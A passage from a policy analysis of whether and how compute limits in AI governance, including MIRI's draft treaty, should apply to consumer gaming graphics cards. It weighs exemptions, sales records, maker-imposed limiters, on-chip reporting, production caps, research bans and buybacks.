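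For data-center chips, the best-supported view is that limits should measure more than computing speed. The bureau added density, then memory bandwidth, then aggregate TPP, and each addition covered something that a limit on one chip's speed had missed. Extra measures can also fail, as the 2022 link condition did.

The support is weaker for gaming cards because their exemption depends on a label rather than a measurement. The 2023 rule's guidance for chip factories contains a promising alternative. Under that guidance, factories should look more closely at an order from a Chinese company if the product will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The H100 has both. The RTX 4090 has 76 billion transistors but uses ordinary graphics memory, so it would not trigger the extra scrutiny. The test is only a warning sign for factories, and a designer could get around it by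 using a different kind of memory, but it sorts today's chips correctly without relying on how they are marketed.

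## What can be done once consumer machines fall inside a limit

Gaming cards still differ from data-center chips in transistor count and memory type, but a gaming card will probably match an H100's computing power between 2028 and 2031. Raising the limit would exempt such cards again. If officials keep the limit where it is, they must decide what to ask of the people who make, sell and own the cards. Their options depend on how many machines there are and who has them.

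### How many gaming cards there are

Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, reports that his research firm counted 11.2 million desktop graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and 44.8 million in 2025, and forecasts 33.6 million for 2028. These figures exclude laptops. He blames the recent fall on memory prices and on buyers rushing to buy before prices rose.

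The number of cards in use is less certain. Peddie's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* forecast 172 million within a few years, and Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* forecast 193 million by 2030. With about 45 million cards sold a year and each used for four years, 180 million is a fair guess for today.

Most of these cards are slow. The game store Steam surveys its users' hardware, and PCGamesN's *AMD GPUs fight back* reports that the most common card around the end of 2025 was NVIDIA's RTX 3060, a mid-range card from 2021. It has a TPP of about 815, or 0.05 H100-equivalents. If that is typical:

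- 180 million × 0.05 = 9 million H100-equivalents.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI article from May, put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put it at more than 15 million in January, so at that pace it would reach about 30 million by December. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which gives gaming cards the same score as TPP does. On paper, gaming cards therefore have nearly a third as much computing power as the world's AI chips. They do training arithmetic at half speed, which would lower that to about 15%.

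Consumer graphics cards' share of AI computing power is shrinking. If the average card sold in 2025 was as fast as an RTX 5060 (0.08 H100-equivalents), that year's sales added about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's in-house chips added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Gaming cards differ from AI chips far more in ownership than in quantity. Five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so inspectors could see most of it by visiting those five. Gaming cards are in well over a hundred million homes, offices and cafés. Their 9 million H100-equivalents would be enough for about 560,000 clusters at the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty.

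Few PC owners have a fast graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Linux usage hits an all-time high in Steam Hardware Survey* puts the RTX 5080 at 0.96% of Steam users in November 2025, ten months after its launch. If the same share holds for all 180 million desktop cards, about 1.7 million of them are RTX 5080s. Steam alone has more than 36 million people online at once, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 seemingly crushes memory shortages*, which implies at least about 350,000 RTX 5080s.

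The survey can be badly wrong in a given month. In February 2026 it showed the RTX 5070's share jumping from 2.87% to 9.42%. Across 180 million cards, that increase would mean nearly 12 million new RTX 5070s, more than the whole industry ships in a quarter.

Many cards have too little memory for serious training. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* reports that a third of Steam users had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory in November 2025, enough to hold the ordinary training state of a model with only half a billion weights.

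### Exempting consumer products

The simplest course is to exempt consumer products from the rule. The exemption can be by type, as in US export rules for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centers, or by use, so that a card loses its exemption when someone installs it in a data center. An exemption does not affect gamers and needs almost no administration.

The risk is that a single buyer could stockpile consumer cards. Aarne and Petrie think governments can accept this risk if they make reasonable efforts to prevent it. They suggest asking randomly chosen distributors to document that a sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. IAPS is more worried. It simulated purchases by Chinese buyers up to 2035 and found that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better enforcement would cut that number to about a third.

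A stockpile of that size could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but it would probably have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

One million RTX 5090s equal 420,000 H100-equivalents. That is between 1% and 2% of the world's AI computing power, which hardly matters to someone who wants to govern only the largest projects. But it is about 26,000 times MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so MIRI would consider the same stockpile very dangerous. Because the two sides disagree about how much unmonitored computing is dangerous, facts about stockpiling can't settle whether an exemption is acceptable.

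IAPS suggests that manufacturers could add some pressure on buyers by voiding the warranty of any consumer card found in a data center and refusing to support its owner. This seems weak because the cards are so much cheaper than data-center GPUs. A buyer could throw away several broken cards for each H100 they would otherwise have bought and still save money.

### Recording sales

Shops could record who buys cards above a set computing power, and officials could search the records for people accumulating cards. American pharmacies have done something similar since 2006 with cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine. They check the buyer's identity, log the sale and limit how much each person can buy per day and per month.

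MIRI's draft does not call for such a register, only for reasonable efforts by governments to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, a level no single gaming card reaches yet. A register of every card with at least the RTX 5080's TPP of about 3,600 would have had to include somewhere between 350,000 and 1.7 million sales of that model in its first ten months, which a national database can handle.

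Random checks are cheaper, but they suit large stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for finding tampered chips by sampling a factory's output, and it applies equally well to sales:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors check one card sale in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of coming across someone who bought 1,000 cards. For someone who bought 38 RTX 5090s, just over MIRI's limit, the chance is under 4%. Checking one sale in a hundred raises it to 32%.

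Full sales records would work better, but a buyer could evade them by buying through friends, from several shops or secondhand. Ansari describes the same weakness in proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers, since a customer turned away by one company can split the work among others. Sales records would still deter businesses, whose accounts and employees could reveal the purchases.

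Officials can also look for a cluster by its electricity use. At full load, 38 RTX 5090s use about 524 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 18 American households. That would stand out in a house but not in a bakery or a small factory. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection, but says that it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing and that nobody has published its rate of false alarms.

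### Limits built in by the maker

A government could require the kind of restriction that NVIDIA already chooses to put on its gaming cards, such as half-speed training and slow links. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lighter method, a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking, so that most consumer chips end up like game consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software.

The closest test of a manufacturer restricting its own chips was NVIDIA's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency miners, who were buying up gaming cards. In February 2021 NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's Ethereum mining speed. The limiter had failed on that card by mid-March. The company shipped a revised version on other models from May 2021, but miners were getting about 70% of full speed on those models by August and full speed by May 2022.

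The revised limiter therefore held completely for about three months and partly for another nine. Miners were numerous and had an unusually strong incentive to break it, because every hour at full speed earned them money. Far fewer people would want to train a forbidden model, but a state that did could afford better engineers. Restrictions probably last longer if the manufacturer leaves the capacity out of the chip, because users can't switch on a link that isn't there.

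Even a restriction that holds may not delay progress for long. The RTX 5090D, which NVIDIA slowed down for China, has 29% less rated AI speed than the RTX 5090. If better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year, they make up for that difference in under four months. At sixfold a year, they do so in a little over two months. Making up for a tenfold cut in speed would take between 15 months and two years.

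Restricting the links between chips would bother gamers least, since most have only one card. It would also achieve less than it once would have, because training methods like DiLoCo need so little communication.

### Chips that report or restrict their own use

A chip could also count its own operations, and report the count or stop at a limit. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. The chip needs a new license when the allowance runs out.
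- The sealed second processor that Aarne and Petrie study watches everything that goes in and out of the AI chip.
- Software reads performance counters that chips like the H100 already contain. Ansari considers this the cheapest design and the weakest against a hostile owner, because manufacturers built the counters for finding faults.

The security hardware would use only a small share of a chip's transistors. Each security block takes fewer than 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would take fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of an H100's total. On a cheap gaming chip like the RTX 5060's, which has about 22 billion transistors, the share would be nearly 2%.

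Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and about 4 more years to deploy them widely. If work started now, the mechanisms would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, after the likely date of the first gaming card that equals an H100. Deployment in gaming cards may take longer, because the estimate is for AI chips in general and gamers replace their hardware slowly.

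Tampering would probably also be hard to prevent in a private home. Aarne and Petrie say early versions of the mechanism could not resist an owner with completely unrestricted access, so they propose that inspectors visit randomly chosen chips to check for tampering. A data center can accommodate such visits, but a household with one graphics card would find them outrageous. Aarne and Petrie conclude that most of these mechanisms would be a poor fit for consumer chips.

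Chips or software that try to recognize AI training can also make mistakes. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training jobs with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but that nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of gaming PCs, 1.8 million owners would come under false suspicion. Games now run small neural networks, which would make training harder to recognize.

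### Stopping faster consumer chips

Governments could instead forbid manufacturers to make consumer chips above a set speed. This would be easy to administer because customers would not have to register anything and officials would deal with only three companies and the few factories that supply them. According to Wccftech, 74% of Steam users had NVIDIA graphics chips in November 2025, 18% had AMD and 8% had Intel.

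With a cap at the RTX 5090's level, it would always take 38 cards to exceed 16 H100-equivalents. If there were no cap and flagship cards kept improving at their pace since 2020, one card would be about 12 times as fast in ten years, and three or four would be enough.

Japanese carmakers had a similar cap from 1989 to 2004, when they agreed not to advertise more than 280 metric horsepower. Some of their cars were more powerful than they admitted. A cap on total processing performance (TPP) has the same weakness because the score comes from the maker's datasheet. Officials would need to test cards bought in shops, much as US rules now require testing for H200s going to China.

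How much gamers lose depends on what officials cap. A cap on matrix arithmetic alone would leave graphics speed intact, as in the RTX 5090D, but it would slow the neural networks that draw part of the image in newer games. It would also affect people who edit video or run AI models on their own machines.

*Article VIII* of MIRI's treaty text for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts research on making AI chips and on designing faster or more efficient ones. Whether this covers the next gaming card depends on whether the treaty's agency classes gaming cards as AI chips.

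A cap would also not affect the larger source of improvement, which is better training methods. At a threefold yearly rate, they would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold in ten years, compared with about 12-fold from faster gaming cards.

### Banning research on training with consumer hardware

Article VIII also restricts decentralized training and "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". The treaty's agency would classify restricted work as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if the agency could monitor it. They would have to stop banned work, and governments would also forbid people to fund, publish, teach or host it. The agency could change the categories and the boundary between them.

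Several projects that supply evidence on gaming cards would probably fall under this article. One is the training software by Schultheis and Alistarh, whose communication routines made four RTX 4090s 81% faster on a model with 14 billion weights. That is a larger gain than the last two generations of flagship cards brought, which averaged 72%.

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that without restrictions "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous." They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady yearly gain. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed 7.2-fold. A jump of that size would let the 37 RTX 5090s the draft permits do the work of about 270, with little warning.

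Their precedents come mostly from nuclear weapons and cryptography. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the government has put secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patents. Secrecy has had limits in both fields. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech. In 2000 the government gave up most of its export controls on encryption software, which by then had spread around the world.

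The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium also made nuclear secrecy more effective, but someone who learns a forbidden training method needs only a gaming PC to try it. Many such methods are already public, so a ban would have to stop new ones. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. But more people can probably improve training on a gaming card, since they don't need a company's cluster to test their ideas.

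### Machines already sold

Sales records, factory restrictions, on-chip mechanisms and production caps apply only to new machines. Peddie expects buyers to purchase 33.6 million cards in 2028. If sales stayed at that level and every new card replaced an old one, replacing 180 million cards would take 5.4 years.

In practice, replacing older cards takes longer. PCGamesN notes that NVIDIA's GTX 1650, from 2019, was still among the five most common cards on Steam when the RTX 3060 was the most common. In 2026, TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* reported a rumor that the RTX 3060 would return to shops because newer memory was scarce.

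If owners retire a fifth of the remaining old cards each year, a third will still be in use after five years and about a tenth after ten. A rule that began in 2028 would cover most cards by about 2033 and nearly all of them by 2038. The remaining tenth would still hold about 1 million H100-equivalents, enough for 60,000 clusters at MIRI's limit. That is an upper estimate of the danger, because the cards would be old, slow and scattered, and very few people would try to gather 300 RTX 3060s in one place.

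Governments could speed this up by buying cards back. At the RTX 3060's launch price of $329, buying all 180 million cards would cost about $59 billion, much less than the hundreds of billions that companies spend on AI infrastructure each year. Buying only the RTX 5080s at their launch price of $999 would cost at most about $1.7 billion. Buybacks have worked for a consumer product before: Australia bought back about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997, though owners there faced criminal penalties for keeping a banned weapon. A bigger obstacle than money seems to be that nobody has a list of who owns the gaming cards.

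An aggregate limit has the advantage of applying to old and new cards alike. Someone with 38 RTX 5090s would have to declare them no matter when they bought them, while someone with one would never be inspected. A research ban also affects old machines, since it limits what their owners can learn to do with them.

### Privacy, ownership and cost

The privacy objection is weakest against sales records, which reveal only that someone owns a powerful card, and strongest against chips that report what their owner is doing. Scher and colleagues respond to the broader objection that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. They think a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people is the greater danger, and that narrow legal powers, shared international control and openness would limit abuse.

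That reply is reasonable for data centers. It doesn't justify monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues oppose too.

The ownership objection holds that people who paid for a machine should decide what it does. It applies most strongly to changes made after the sale. In 2010 Sony released a PlayStation 3 update that removed the option to install another operating system, which some buyers, including research laboratories, had used to turn consoles into cheap computers. Owners who refused the update lost online play. They sued, and Sony settled for $3.75 million. The reply to the objection is that a restriction announced before the sale takes nothing from anyone. That is a good reason to limit manufacturers' restrictions to new products and print them on the box.

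Students, small companies and researchers without access to a data center would lose more than gamers, because gaming cards are the affordable way for them to train models. A research ban would hurt the same people again, because methods for consumer hardware are useful mainly to those who can't afford anything else. MIRI replies that monitored data centers could still rent them computing power for permitted work, but Luo and colleagues estimate that renting costs 2.7 times as much for the same training arithmetic.

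Aarne and Petrie conclude that restrictions on consumer GPUs would probably not justify their administrative costs and their harm to trade and access. That conclusion holds if small clusters can't do anything catastrophic. If they can, the danger far outweighs those drawbacks, and the remaining question is whether the restrictions would work.

The table sets each instrument against the three views on how limits should change.

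| Instrument | Reaches machines already sold? | Fixed limit that may be lowered | Limit that rises with hardware | Limit that measures more than speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting consumer products | Yes, by leaving them alone | Leaves large stockpiles outside the rule | Fits well, with checks on bulk buyers | Needed until a technical test can replace the marketing label |
| Recording sales | No | Useful, but would miss many clusters of about 38 cards | Worth doing only for bulk purchases | Could record memory and links as well as speed |
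| Maker limits on AI speed or links | No | Buys months, or a year or two if severe | Slows the rise of any limit tied to gaming cards | Fits best, since it preserves the gap in links and training speed |
| On-chip reporting or restriction | No | Probably too late, and too intrusive at home | Better suited to data-center chips | Could count actual operations instead of rated speed |
| Cap on faster consumer chips | No | Keeps the number of cards needed constant | Conflicts with it | Could cap matrix arithmetic and spare graphics |
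| Ban on research into consumer training | Yes, indirectly | Essential, because better methods outrun every hardware measure | Unnecessary if large developers stay ahead | Covers gains that no datasheet shows |
| Buying back old cards | Yes | A last resort if small clusters prove dangerous | Unnecessary | Could target cards with the most memory |
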